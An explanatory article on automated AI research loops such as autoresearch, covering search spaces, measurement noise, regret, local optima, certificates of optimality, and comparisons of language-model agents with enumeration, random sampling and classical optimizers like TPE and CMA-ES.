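# Why an automated research loop's best result need not be the best achievable

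## How an automated research loop works and what it reports

In an automated research loop, a language-model agent repeatedly proposes changes to a piece of work, tests them and uses the results to choose the next ones. The agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, with tools that let it edit files and run programs. The work is usually code, such as a script that trains a neural network. After hundreds of cycles, the version with the best test result may be a large and real improvement on the starting point, but a much better version may exist that the loop never tried.

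The best-known example is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, released in March 2026. Its agent improves the training of a different, far smaller language model, not itself. The setup is simple enough to describe completely.

### One cycle of autoresearch

*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) divides the work among three files. A person writes the agent's instructions in plain text in `program.md`. The agent edits `train.py`, about 630 lines of Python that define and train a small language model. Neither edits `prepare.py` during the search, because it supplies the training text and the code that measures the result.

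A cycle begins when the agent picks a change to `train.py`. Tan's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* reproduces the chart of one run, in which 15 of 83 experiments were kept. The chart's labels describe some of the changes. One halved the batch, the amount of text the model processes between two updates, from 524,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 262,000, so that more updates fitted into the same time. Another made the network nine layers deep. Others shortened the stretch of preceding text that some layers can use, or raised a learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's parameters.

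The agent then runs the edited script on a single graphics processor (GPU). Whatever the edit, training stops after five minutes, not counting start-up, so about 12 experiments fit into an hour and about 100 into a night. Because of this limit, a large network that would do best after a day of training loses if it learns too slowly in the first five minutes. A faster chip also gets through more training in that time, so Karpathy warns that people cannot compare results across machines.

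Next comes the measurement, on text that the model did not train on. The measure is bits per byte, and lower is better. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the less probability it gave to the token that actually follows, the more bits it would need to encode that token. For a text of B bytes, split into tokens w₁ to w_N:

bits per byte = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

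Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte, so a model that reaches 0.97 bits per byte could compress the text to about an eighth of its size. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens keeps the figure from depending on how finely the vocabulary splits the text, so different architectures can be compared fairly.

At the end of each cycle, the agent keeps the edit if bits per byte fell, and starts the next experiment from the edited script. Otherwise, it reverts to the earlier script and tries something else. It therefore discards a slightly worse script even if further edits might lead to a better one. VentureBeat reports that in one overnight run of 126 experiments, the agent reduced bits per byte by 2.8%, from 0.9979 to 0.9697. A user asked whether anyone would notice a drop of that size. Karpathy replied that the loop optimizes performance for a given amount of computing and that "these are real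 and substantial gains".

### Candidates, scores and noise

A *candidate* is one complete design that an automated research loop tests. In autoresearch, that is a whole version of `train.py`, with the latest edit and all the edits kept earlier. The *score* is the number the loop tries to improve. The *search space* is the set of candidates the setup allows. In autoresearch it is enormous, since the agent may rewrite any line of the script, but it excludes a different training dataset, for example, because `prepare.py` fixes the data. The *best so far* is the candidate with the best measured score at a given point in the search.

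The same terms apply to very different work. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used a variant of autoresearch to speed up Liquid, the company's open-source engine for filling web page templates. Willison (2026) reports that Liquid ran 53% faster on its benchmark after about 120 experiments with the coding agent Pi. Here, a candidate is a version of Liquid, and its score is its speed. The project's 974 unit tests limit the search space, since a fast version that breaks templates is useless.

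Measuring the same candidate twice can give two different scores. Training starts from random parameters and may take its data in random order. A *random seed* is a number that fixes these choices so that a rerun repeats them, and a different seed produces a slightly different model. Reusing a seed does not guarantee the same result, because a GPU may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a related loop many times for *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* and deliberately left this rounding effect out of its agents' instructions, but the agents discovered it in 42 of roughly 100 runs. The rounding effect is much smaller than the effect of changing the seed, so an agent that knows about it can compare two candidates on a shared seed and detect smaller differences with the same compute.

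In symbols, let x be a candidate and y its measured score:

y = f(x) + noise

The *true score* f(x) is the average score x would reach over endless repeats with fresh seeds and fresh validation text of the same kind. *Measurement noise* is the difference between one measured score and that average. Higher scores are better unless stated otherwise, so bits per byte is given a minus sign. Under the keep-or-revert rule, a new candidate x with measured score y_x replaces the best so far, b, whenever y_x > y_b. Because the rule compares measured scores rather than true ones, a candidate can win because its true score is higher or because its noise happened to be favourable, and one measurement is not enough to tell which.

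Averaging over several seeds reduces the effect of chance in individual training runs, but not the effect of the particular text on which the loop measures every candidate. Machine-learning researchers therefore keep separate sets of data. The model adjusts its parameters to the *training data*, and the loop scores candidates on the *validation data*. In autoresearch, according to a guide on skills.sh, the validation data are the last slice of the downloaded text, and no model trains on them. They still influence the outcome, because every decision to keep or revert a change depends on them. After hundreds of decisions, the surviving script may suit that slice a little better than it suits other text. Within days of the release, one user asked Karpathy whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set. *Test data* are used neither to train models nor to choose between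 candidates. An evaluation on them is called a *held-out test*, and the autoresearch cycle does not include one.

### The nanochat run

Autoresearch is a cut-down version of nanochat, Karpathy's open codebase for training a small chat model from scratch. One setting, the depth (number of layers), controls the model's size, and the code works out the width, learning rates and length of training from it. *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025) has a public leaderboard for the "time to GPT-2", which is how long a machine with eight H100 GPUs must train a model before the model outperforms GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019 over 168 hours. The leaderboard measures performance with CORE, a score that combines 22 language evaluations, on which GPT-2 scores 0.2565. In early March 2026 the record was 2.02 hours.

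Karpathy then left an agent to work on a 12-layer nanochat model for two days. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that it ran 700 experiments, 20 of which produced improvements. Karpathy applied those changes together to a 24-layer model, which cut the time to GPT-2 by 11%, to 1.80 hours, in a project he had believed was already well tuned. Among other things, the agent had caught his oversights in attention scaling and regularization. The notes in nanochat's *Leaderboard* credit all the improvements in the new record to the agent, which ran in a private version of autoresearch, but do not name the language model behind it. The public repository suggests Claude or Codex but lets the user choose.

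The figure of 20 is approximate. Tan gives a count from a few days earlier, also for the full nanochat code, of 276 experiments with 29 kept. That count may come from an early stage of the same run, in which case some of the 29 later dropped out, or from a separate run.

The speed-up is hard to attribute to chance, even though CORE scores are noisy. For the earlier record of 2.02 hours, Karpathy ran the same command seven times and got scores from 0.2512 to 0.2677. Only four of the seven runs beat GPT-2, so the record was based on their average of 0.2571. For the new record, he ran five identical runs. These averaged 0.2690 with less training, higher than the best of the earlier seven. The agent had been working on the validation loss of a model half as deep, so the gain carried over to both a larger model and a different measure. VentureBeat describes the changes as additive, meaning that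 each still helped on top of the others, but the leaderboard figures measure only their combined effect.

The same notes contain a small sign that 1.80 hours was not the limit. Karpathy had turned the better recipe into a shorter training run by cutting the ratio of training tokens to model parameters from 9.5 to 8.7. He thought 8.6 might also have worked, but decided that it was "not worth splitting hairs", and faster records have followed since. The step just before the agent's record cut the time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, a percentage gain more than twice the agent's. It came from a new training dataset that a contributor had found, a change that an agent in the public version of autoresearch could not have made.

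Newer models have since worked on a similar task. Prime Intellect ran 153 loops with 18 models, where the goal was to train a 124-million-parameter network to a fixed validation loss in as few steps as possible. Claude Fable 5 made the largest reduction, from a baseline of 3,290 steps to 2,726, while Claude Opus 5 reached 2,920 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,042. To claim a record, an agent had to train its candidate on eight fixed seeds and beat the target loss on average by some margin, which is a much stricter rule than keeping any candidate that scored better once.

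### Populations and teams of agents

Autoresearch has one agent and one current script, whereas evolutionary systems keep a population of programs. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, stores many programs and their scores in a database. At each step it draws one program as a parent and a few others as inspiration, then prompts the company's Gemini models for a modified version of the parent. An automatic evaluator scores the new program, which can then enter the database and become a parent itself. The draw favours high scores but allows for variety, so a program that is not the best so far can still be chosen. This is meant to keep the search from settling on a local optimum, a candidate that no single permitted change improves. METR (2026), which measures what AI agents can do, lists AlphaEvolve's faster GPU kernels (small programs that run on graphics chips) and the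 nanochat speed-ups as anecdotes about what agents have contributed to AI research on their own.

Other systems run several agents at once. On the night of 8 March 2026, 35 agents on the network of a company called Hyperspace ran 333 experiments and shared their successes with one another. According to VentureBeat, one agent found that a standard recipe for setting the initial parameters cut its loss by 21%, and within hours 23 others had used it in their own experiments. Karpathy wants to develop autoresearch in the same direction. Kahn quotes him as saying the goal is to emulate a research community, not "a single PhD student".

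### The log

All these loops keep a log. In autoresearch, each experiment adds a line with the code version, its bits per byte, the memory it used, a short description of the edit, and the outcome (kept, discarded or crashed). Failures can make up most of the log. When one user ran the loop overnight on a Mac Mini, 26 of 35 experiments failed or crashed. In the notation above, the log is a list of pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, and the winner is the x with the highest y.

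A discarded line records only that one edit to one particular script did not improve the score when the loop tried it. The idea behind the edit may have been sound but the code faulty, or the edit might help once other parts of the script have changed. Prime Intellect found that the weaker models in its runs treated their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad.

A night's log has scores for only about a hundred of the versions of `train.py` that the agent could have written, so the best result in it may not be the best achievable. Karpathy writes that, because every experiment gets the same five minutes, autoresearch "will find the most optimal model for your platform in that time budget". His point is that the search tunes the result to the machine it runs on, which is fair, but "most optimal" taken literally is a claim about every version the agent could have written.

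## The gap between the best result found and the best achievable

Calling the winning script of an overnight run "the best" can mean any of four things. The weakest claim is that the script improves on the starting point. The run that lowered bits per byte from 0.9979 to 0.9697 supports this directly, because the loop measured both scripts. A stronger claim is that the script is a local optimum, so no single permitted change would improve it. The third claim is stronger still: no script in the search space has a better true score. The script's true score would then be the *best achievable result*, meaning the best true score possible within a stated search space and under stated conditions. For autoresearch, the conditions include the five minutes of training and the particular GPU. The strongest claim is that nobody could do better even by changing the search space, for instance by using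 different training data.

Widening a search space can improve the best achievable result but never worsen it, since every old candidate is still available. The new dataset that cut nanochat's training time improved the best achievable result this way, and the same happens in mathematics. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran three search methods with Gemini 2.5 models on a problem where lower is better. All three stopped at 0.3521, then reached 0.3482 after the researchers reformulated the problem.

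### Regret

The *regret* of a search is the distance from its best so far to the best achievable result. Let x* be a candidate with the highest true score in the search space, and b the best so far:

regret = f(x*) − f(b)

Regret is never negative, and it is zero when b is as good as anything in the space. It has two parts. If m is the candidate with the highest true score among those the loop tested, then

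regret = [f(x*) − f(m)] + [f(m) − f(b)]

The first bracket is the loss from never testing x*. The second is the loss from choosing b over m because noise made b look better. Repeated measurements of the leading candidates can shrink the second bracket but not the first.

Nobody can calculate the regret from the log alone, because the log does not identify f(x*). Two search spaces could be identical except for one candidate that the loop never tests. The regret could be zero in one space, where that candidate is mediocre, and large in the other, where it is excellent, yet the loop would write the same log in both. Even if the loop had tested x*, the log alone would not show that x* was the best candidate.

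The level at which the curve of the best result so far flattens can be lower than the best achievable result, because the curve shows only where one way of searching is heading. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, fitted such curves to a project in which Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro designed systems for detecting collisions in dashcam video. The score was average precision, which runs from 0 to 1. Li estimates that the agents' search was approaching 0.994, while a search of 172 randomly drawn designs from the same search space was approaching 0.976. (Elsewhere in the paper the best score is 0.9245, so these two figures are useful only for comparison with each other.) Anyone who had seen only the random search would have set the best achievable result at least 0.018 too low. The agents' curve could also flatten below the best achievable result.

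### A trap with two settings

An invented example shows how a loop can stop before finding the best achievable result. Suppose a training script has only two settings, each with two possible values, and that enough repeated runs have removed the noise. The figures are losses, so lower is better.

| | High learning rate | Low learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 8 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| Depth 12 | 1.010 | 0.970 |

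The loop starts at depth 8 with the high learning rate, where the loss is 0.990. It lowers the learning rate, gets 0.995 and reverts. It then tries depth 12, gets 1.010 and reverts again. Making both changes together would give 0.970, but if the loop can make only one change at a time and keeps only improvements, it stays at 0.990. The score is the negative of the loss, so the regret is −0.970 − (−0.990) = 0.020.

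The trap exists because the settings interact. Alone, the two changes raise the loss by 0.005 and 0.020. If their effects simply added up, making both changes would give a loss of 1.015, but the actual loss is 0.045 lower. Something similar could happen in a real network if the deeper version were unstable at a learning rate that suited the shallower one. The log would list both changes as discarded, although the best script uses both.

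If the loop can change both settings in one step, it can go straight from 0.990 to 0.970, even though all four losses are the same as before. Whether a candidate is a local optimum therefore depends on the permitted moves as well as the scores. A looser rule for keeping candidates would also work here, since a loop that kept the 0.995 script for one more cycle could reach 0.970 from there.

Changing more settings at once requires more experiments to cover the possibilities. With 20 settings of two values each, there are 20 single changes, 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. At autoresearch's pace of 12 experiments an hour, testing the pairs alone would take about 16 hours, and testing all 1,048,576 combinations would take about ten years.

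Autoresearch puts almost no limit on the size of a move, because the agent may rewrite all of `train.py` in one edit. Strictly speaking, every script is then one move away from every other, so only the best script in the entire space is a local optimum. In practice, the search is limited to the edits the agent proposes. A script that has beaten a hundred proposed edits may not be a local optimum, because an edit the agent hasn't tried could still improve it.

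### Why "nothing helps any more" is not enough

A loop's current script can fall short of the best achievable even after the loop has tried a great many candidates, kept only changes that improved the script, and gone some time without finding another improvement. These are the usual reasons for stopping. Nearly the same reasons applied in the example, where the loop had tried three of the four possible candidates and no single change would have helped, yet the untried candidate was better.

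The number of candidates tried matters only relative to the size of the search space. Li's project completed 10,469 experiments, far more than most. But its search space had 108,000 combinations of discrete choices, such as the type of network and the batch size, and each combination also had six to eight continuous settings. Even if every experiment had used a different combination, the project would have tried less than a tenth of the combinations.

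If every change the loop kept produced a gain larger than the noise, that is good evidence that the result improved on the starting point. It is not evidence about the changes the loop discarded or never tried. The 20 changes in the nanochat run sped up training, but people set faster records afterwards.

The claim that nothing helps any more reflects only what the agent has tried lately. The agent may have run out of ideas, or good ideas may be failing for some unrelated reason, as in Li's project, where several periods without improvement ended when software bugs were fixed.

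The conclusion does follow if something more is true of the search space. One such property is convexity. A loss L is convex if, for any two settings x and z and any t between 0 and 1,

L(tz + (1 − t)x) ≤ tL(z) + (1 − t)L(x)

Suppose z has a lower loss than x. Then the right-hand side is below L(x) for every t above zero, however small, so there are better settings arbitrarily close to x. A setting with no better neighbours is therefore the best anywhere. A loop can rely on this only if it can take small steps in every direction. A convex loss can have the four values in the table, with a narrow valley running diagonally from 0.990 to 0.970, and a loop that changes one setting at a time in large jumps would still get stuck. Convexity does not apply to many edits to a training script, because there is no halfway point between two different optimizers.

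Complete enumeration also works if the space is finite and the loop measures every candidate accurately enough to identify the best one. In the example, this requires measuring four candidates.

The remaining route is a bound, a number U that no candidate in the space can exceed:

f(b) ≤ f(x*) ≤ U

The regret is then at most U − f(b), and if U equals f(b), nothing better exists. A *certificate of optimality* is a proof, a matching bound or a complete enumeration that shows this. A *reference solution* is a good solution that someone obtained independently. If its true score is f(r), the regret is at least f(r) − f(b).

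A search can find the best achievable result decades before anyone proves that it is the best. In 1979 Walter Trump packed 11 squares of side 1 into a larger square of side 3.877084. According to the Squares Project's *11 Unit Squares in a Square*, the proof that no smaller square can hold them came in 2026. Trump's packing therefore had zero regret for 47 years before anyone could be sure of it.

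### The kissing number in 11 dimensions

The kissing number is the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions it is 12. Isaac Newton thought this was the answer in 1694, while the astronomer David Gregory thought 13 might fit, and nobody proved it was 12 until 1953. The kissing number in 11 dimensions is still unknown, and AI systems have worked on it repeatedly.

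An arrangement is a list of vectors of length 1 that point from the centre towards the touching spheres. The spheres do not overlap if every two vectors are at least 60 degrees apart, which means that their inner product is at most ½. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found 593 such vectors. The previous record was 592, by Mikhail Ganzhinov of Aalto University, according to HIIT's *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds*. Checking all 175,528 pairs of vectors proves that the kissing number is at least 593, but it does not show whether a different arrangement could have 594.

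Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026) describes a public platform where AI agents post solutions to open problems and build on one another's work. Together AI identifies the agents by their screen names and does not say which models they ran on. On 8 April 2026 an agent submitted an arrangement of 604 spheres that overlapped very slightly. Other agents reduced the total overlap from about 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻⁵⁰ and then rounded the coordinates to exact whole numbers, which gave a valid arrangement by 11 April. AlphaEvolve's 593 was a real improvement, but the new arrangement shows that its regret was at least 11.

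A near miss like the one of 8 April proves nothing until someone repairs it. In 12 dimensions, where the record is 841, *Structure of kissing arrangements in R¹²* (2026) reports 842 vectors with a largest inner product of 0.5009, just over the limit of ½. Attempts to bring it down to ½ had failed.

Proving an upper bound takes a different kind of work, because the proof must cover every possible arrangement, including those nobody has thought of. The classic method adds up a well-chosen polynomial P over all pairs of vectors. P(t) must be zero or negative whenever the inner product t is between −1 and ½. It must also be a sum, with non-negative weights, of certain standard polynomials for the dimension, whose constant term has a weight c₀ above zero. For any N vectors of length 1, the sum of P over all N² ordered pairs is then at least c₀N². In a kissing arrangement, pairs of different vectors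 add nothing positive, and each vector paired with itself adds P(1), so the sum is at most N × P(1). Putting the two together gives

N ≤ P(1) / c₀

In 8 and 24 dimensions, a good choice of P gives an upper bound equal to the size of a known arrangement, so that arrangement is the best achievable. In 11 dimensions, even stronger versions of the method leave a wide gap. The table in *Conic optimization for extremal geometry* (2025) lists an upper bound of 868, while the lower bound was still 604 in September 2026, according to *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (Takhanov and Yun, 2026). The regret of the arrangement of size 604 could therefore be anything from 0 to 264.

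Gideoni and colleagues gave each of their three methods $20 worth of Gemini 2.5 calls on the 11-dimensional problem. One method reached 402 spheres and the other two reached 438. The reference solution has 604, so even the better result was at least 166 short of the best achievable. Without that reference, the agreement between two methods might have suggested that 438 was the maximum.

Experts have also wrongly concluded from a lack of progress that the best known results were the best achievable. According to *Conic optimization for extremal geometry*, mathematicians widely believed that the record arrangements in the standard book on the subject were optimal. HIIT writes that no record below dimension 16 had improved for two decades before AlphaEvolve's result.

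Takhanov and Yun's results are a real example of the two-setting trap. Takhanov and Yun started from record arrangements that PackingStar, a reinforcement-learning system, had found in 25 to 31 dimensions. Each arrangement consists of a large block of vectors and a smaller one, with some slack between them. They rotated the whole smaller block at once, which made room for two more spheres in each of dimensions 26, 27 and 28, and for one more in dimension 29.

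In dimensions 25, 30 and 31, Takhanov and Yun's search over rotations found no gap. They point out that this does not prove there was none, and in all three cases a different kind of move then made room. In dimension 25, some of the vectors sit at a height of about 0.577 above or below the equator of the central sphere. Takhanov and Yun moved them all toward the equator together. The arrangement stays valid throughout, but only when the height is exactly 0.5 is there room for a sphere at each pole, which raises the total from 197,056 to 197,058. A loop that counted spheres after each small step would have recorded no progress until the last step.

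### Where AI can certify an optimum

AI systems now prove theorems, including theorems about what is impossible, so an agent can sometimes certify its own best result when the question has a precise mathematical statement. Ganesh (2026), in *Climbing the SkyLadder*, had an AI agent work on how small a Kochen–Specker set can be. Physicists use these sets of directions in space to show that quantum measurements cannot simply reveal values fixed in advance. The agent's search covered all 1,748,733 structures that could have led to a set of 24, and none did, so the minimum is at least 25. Separate programs checked that the enumeration was complete, and the proof language Lean verified that those checkers are sound, so nobody has to trust the agent's search code. The earlier bound of 24 had taken two searches of about 12,000 processor-hours each, while the agent's search ran on a laptop.

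A much more famous example is the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture by an unreleased internal model, which OpenAI released in October 2026. A unique game is a puzzle with many variables and constraints, where each constraint links two variables and the value of either one determines the value the other must have. If all the constraints can hold at once, a solution is easy to find by trying values for one variable and working out the values they force on the others. The conjecture is about puzzles where almost all the constraints, but not quite all, can hold at once. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) gives the exact result: for any small ε and δ, and a large enough set of values, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which some assignment satisfies at least a share 1 − ε of the constraints from puzzles in which no assignment satisfies more than a share δ. NP-hard means that a fast method for this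 problem would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most researchers believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the result implies it is NP-hard, for a whole range of optimization problems, to do even slightly better than semidefinite programming, one of the field's main tools. One such problem is Max-Cut, where the task is to divide the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. The Goemans–Williamson algorithm, a semidefinite method from the 1990s, guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum. OpenAI's model also proved directly that guaranteeing any higher share is NP-hard. If the candidates are fast algorithms and the score is the share they guarantee, then f(b) and U are both about 0.878, and the old algorithm is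 the best achievable, provided that NP-hard problems have no fast solution. This limit applies to guarantees across all networks, and a better division of one particular network may still be easy to find.

The same release also contained the opposite result, for a method that could be improved. Since the 1960s, the best general method for computing a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, had needed a number of steps proportional to n log n for n data points. Aaronson lists a proof that slightly fewer steps are enough. Both methods had gone unbeaten for decades, but only one was the best possible, and nobody could have worked out which from how long they had lasted.

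### Why training recipes rarely have a bound

The proofs about kissing numbers and Max-Cut rely on properties that all candidates share. For example, every arrangement of vectors obeys the inequality with the polynomial P. Training scripts share no useful property of this kind. A script's true score results from a vast number of arithmetic operations on a particular body of text, and the only known way to find it is to run the script.

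In theory, a model's average loss can't be lower than the entropy of the source, which is the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect model. But nobody knows the entropy of ordinary web text exactly, and it would be a poor guide anyway because it doesn't account for the five-minute limit on training. The only lower limit known for certain is 0 bits per byte, which would put the regret of the script that scored 0.9697 between 0 and 0.9697.

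Tighter bounds exist for simplified problems. When a loss is smooth and convex, theorists know how many steps any gradient-based method needs in the worst case, and existing methods match that number up to a constant factor. But a neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, and a worst case over all possible problems gives little information about one dataset on one GPU.

A better theorem prover would not remove the difficulty by itself. Someone must first write down the claim to be proved, and Ganesh lists the mathematical specification among the things a reader still has to trust. For autoresearch, the specification would have to include the training text, how the chip rounds numbers and every program that could finish in five minutes. Once these are fixed, the set of programs is finite, so enumerating it is possible in principle. But there are about 10¹⁹⁸ ways to fill a single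 line of 100 characters, and although most of them would not run, too many would to check them all.

Researchers can show that a training recipe is the best in its search space if the space is small enough to test every recipe. For example, five depths and four learning rates give 20 recipes, and training each with five seeds takes 100 runs, or about one night of autoresearch. This would identify the best of the 20 unless the top recipes are too close to separate from noise. Adding a sixth depth would require new runs.

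## How an agent's search compares with enumeration, random sampling and classical optimizers

Enumerating 20 training recipes takes one night and doesn't require an agent. A more informative test needs a search space that a program can enumerate but an agent can only sample, such as the one provided by a social network of 62 dolphins.

### Enumeration on the dolphin network

Ran, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *An Important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers*, had language models search for the best way to monitor this network through four of its members. In the simulation, each dolphin is a node with a changing state, and linked nodes influence one another. The task is to pick four nodes whose average state stays as close as possible to the average of all 62. The score is the error, so lower is better. The number of possible sets is

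(62 × 61 × 60 × 59) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 557,845

A computer can calculate the error of every candidate set of four nodes, and the smallest error is 0.004041. Because enumeration checks every candidate, it needs no judgement about which ones look promising, and it supports the claim that no set of four nodes does better.

Ran and colleagues gave each optimizer 3,100 evaluations, enough to test about 0.6% of the sets, and ran it five times. They used two designs, ExLLM and PiEvo. ExLLM is an evolutionary loop in which a model modifies and combines earlier sets and keeps notes on what worked. PiEvo keeps a written list of design principles and revises it when results differ from its predictions.

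| Optimizer | Mean best error | Above the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| ExLLM with GPT-5.4 | 0.004071 | 0.7% |
| PiEvo | 0.004098 | 1.4% |
| ExLLM with Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.004115 | 1.8% |
| ExLLM with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.004216 | 4.3% |
| ExLLM with Qwen3.5 | 0.004234 | 4.8% |

One PiEvo run found the optimum, but without the enumeration nobody could have known that its regret was zero. In all five rows of the table, progress had almost stopped before the halfway point, on average after 657 to 1,291 evaluations. Someone reading only the logs would have seen plateaus at slightly different levels, with more than 99% of the sets untested. The optimum is usually unknown, as it is for a larger network in the same study, where choosing five nodes out of 217 gives 3.8 billion possible sets.

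### What random draws guarantee

Uniform random sampling gives every candidate the same chance and ignores earlier results. This makes it possible to calculate what a given number of draws achieves. Suppose a candidate counts as good if it belongs to the top fraction q of the search space. One draw misses the good candidates with probability 1 − q, and n independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance that at least one draw is good is therefore

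1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The chance that 59 random draws all miss the top 5% of candidates is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.048, so the chance that at least one lands there is just over 95%. Reaching the same 95% chance takes 299 draws for the top 1% and 2,995 for the top 0.1%. These numbers don't depend on how many candidates the space contains, how many settings there are or how the settings interact.

On the dolphin network, 3,100 random draws would have a 95% chance of including one of roughly the 539 best sets. On average, the best set drawn would rank about 180th. One such run would have a 0.56% chance of drawing the optimum, but the 25 runs in the table would have about a 13% chance of drawing it at least once. Finding the optimum once in 25 runs is therefore weak evidence that the models searched better than chance.

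The guarantee applies to a candidate's rank and does not limit its regret. In a hypothetical set of a million training scripts, the best reaches 0.90 bits per byte and the rest are spread evenly between 0.97 and 1.00. A researcher who draws 59 scripts at random will very probably get one at 0.9715 or better, which is in the top 5%. The chance of drawing the best script is about 0.006%, and without it the regret is at least 0.07. If the best script were at 0.97, the same 59 draws would probably come within 0.0015 of it.

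The meaning of "top 5%" also depends on how the researcher draws candidates. For a learning rate between 0.005 and 0.2, 77% of draws exceed 0.05 if all values are equally likely, but only 38% do on a logarithmic scale, which gives each doubling the same weight. A candidate in the top 5% under one scheme may not be in the top 5% under the other.

An agent's proposals come with no such guarantee, because they are neither uniform nor independent. The chance that its next proposal is good depends on its training, its instructions and the results so far, and is unknown. It may be far above q, which is the reason for using an agent, or close to zero. If the model rates the best region as unreasonable, 59,000 proposals could miss it as easily as 59. One remedy is to reserve every tenth experiment for a uniform draw. Then 590 experiments, about two days of autoresearch, include 59 random ones, and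 the 95% figure holds whatever the agent does with the other 531.

*When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where a model missed a region that random draws reached. On eight tabular datasets, Claude Haiku proposed a type of classifier and its hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate), starting from a sensible default. On the vehicle dataset, it stayed close to that default and reached 73.3% test accuracy, while 40 random draws reached 82.4%. Haiku had only 12 evaluations, but extending its search to 40 did not improve its result on this dataset. In repeats of the experiment with other models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-max reached 82.0%, while GPT-5-chat reached 75.1% and the rest did no better than GPT-5-chat. The choice of model made no difference on the other seven datasets.

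The same experiment shows how a good starting point can be mistaken for good search. Haiku's loop scored the default before it called the model, and the default averaged 88.7% over the eight datasets in cross-validation, a test on parts of the training data that the classifier has not seen. The first random draw averaged 83.7%. When random search also began from the default, Haiku led by 0.20 percentage points after two evaluations, had no lead after five, and was 0.37 points behind after 12. Autoresearch also starts from a script that an expert has tuned, so a fair comparison has to give every method the same starting point.

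### How TPE and CMA-ES choose

Classical optimizers use earlier results, as agents do, but they follow fixed numerical rules and know nothing about what the settings mean. TPE, the tree-structured Parzen estimator, works like this:

1. Test a few candidates at random.
2. Sort the results into a good group, for example the best tenth, and the rest.
3. Estimate how common each value of a setting is in the good group, ℓ(x), and among the rest, g(x).
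4. Generate some new candidates from ℓ and choose the one with the highest ratio ℓ(x)/g(x).
5. Test it, add the result to the record, and return to step 2.

A ratio of 5 means a value is five times as common among the good candidates as among the others. Candidates that crash are put in the second group, so TPE soon avoids the values that cause crashes. The standard version estimates each setting separately and can overlook interactions between settings. But it chooses every setting again for each candidate, so it can escape the two-setting trap, where the loop had to change depth and learning rate together.

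CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, keeps a cloud of probability over the search space and moves it towards better scores. Three quantities describe the cloud: its centre m, its overall size σ, and a matrix C that gives its shape. A new candidate is

x = m + σz

where z is a random vector from a normal distribution with covariance C. CMA-ES draws a batch of candidates, ranks them by score and moves m towards the average of the best. It then stretches C in the directions that led to good candidates. If successive moves of m point the same way, it increases σ to take larger steps, and if they cancel out, it reduces σ.

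The covariance matrix C records which settings should change together. If deeper networks do well only at low learning rates, the good candidates lie along a diagonal, and the cloud of samples stretches along it. Later samples then tend to pair greater depth with a lower learning rate.

Neither TPE nor CMA-ES covers much of a large search space, so when one stops improving, the researcher has a good candidate but no proof that it is the best achievable. That candidate can still serve as a reference solution for an agent that searched the same space.

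### Nine methods on autoresearch

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, made this comparison on autoresearch itself. A program collected the 14 settings that Karpathy's `train.py` defines as named constants, including the depth, the batch size and several learning rates, and the researchers chose a range for each. Every method started from Karpathy's default settings, which scored about 0.991 bits per byte, and had 24 hours of training time on one GPU, split into five-minute runs. They ran each search with three seeds.

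They tested two versions of Karpathy's agent. One could rewrite all of `train.py`, as in the original, while the other could only choose values for the 14 settings, like the classical optimizers. The table lists the main results. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the values a method tried, averaged over the numerical settings, with each range rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Uniform draws would give about 0.29.

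| Method | What it could change | Mean best bits per byte | Runs out of memory | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 17% | 0.138 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 11% | 0.196 |
| Agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | any code | 0.9770 | 5% | – |
| SMAC | 14 settings | 0.9778 | 36% | 0.238 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 16% | 0.158 |
| Agent, Qwen3.5-27B | any code | 0.9814 | 12% | – |
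| Agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro | any code | 0.9826 | 3% | – |
| LLAMBO, Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9862 | 48% | 0.252 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 56% | 0.273 |
| Agent, Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% | 0.035 |

SMAC is a classical optimizer that predicts scores with a collection of decision trees. LLAMBO has a language model predict the scores of candidates from a list of past results.

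The confined agent searched by far the most narrowly and barely improved on the default. It almost never ran out of memory, because it stayed close to a script that worked. Searching widely was not enough either. LLAMBO and random search varied their candidates the most, but about half of their trials used networks too large for the GPU. TPE achieved the best results of the classical methods, varying the settings a good deal while keeping crashes down to 11%.

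Random search also shows that a high rank doesn't guarantee a good result. It made about 568 trials per seed, since crashes end quickly. By the formula, that gives a 95% chance of finding at least one candidate in the top 0.53% of the space, yet its mean result was 0.0105 worse than TPE's in the same space. More than half of the space consists of scripts that crash, so reaching the top 0.53% is easier than it sounds, and some scripts in that group are much better than others.

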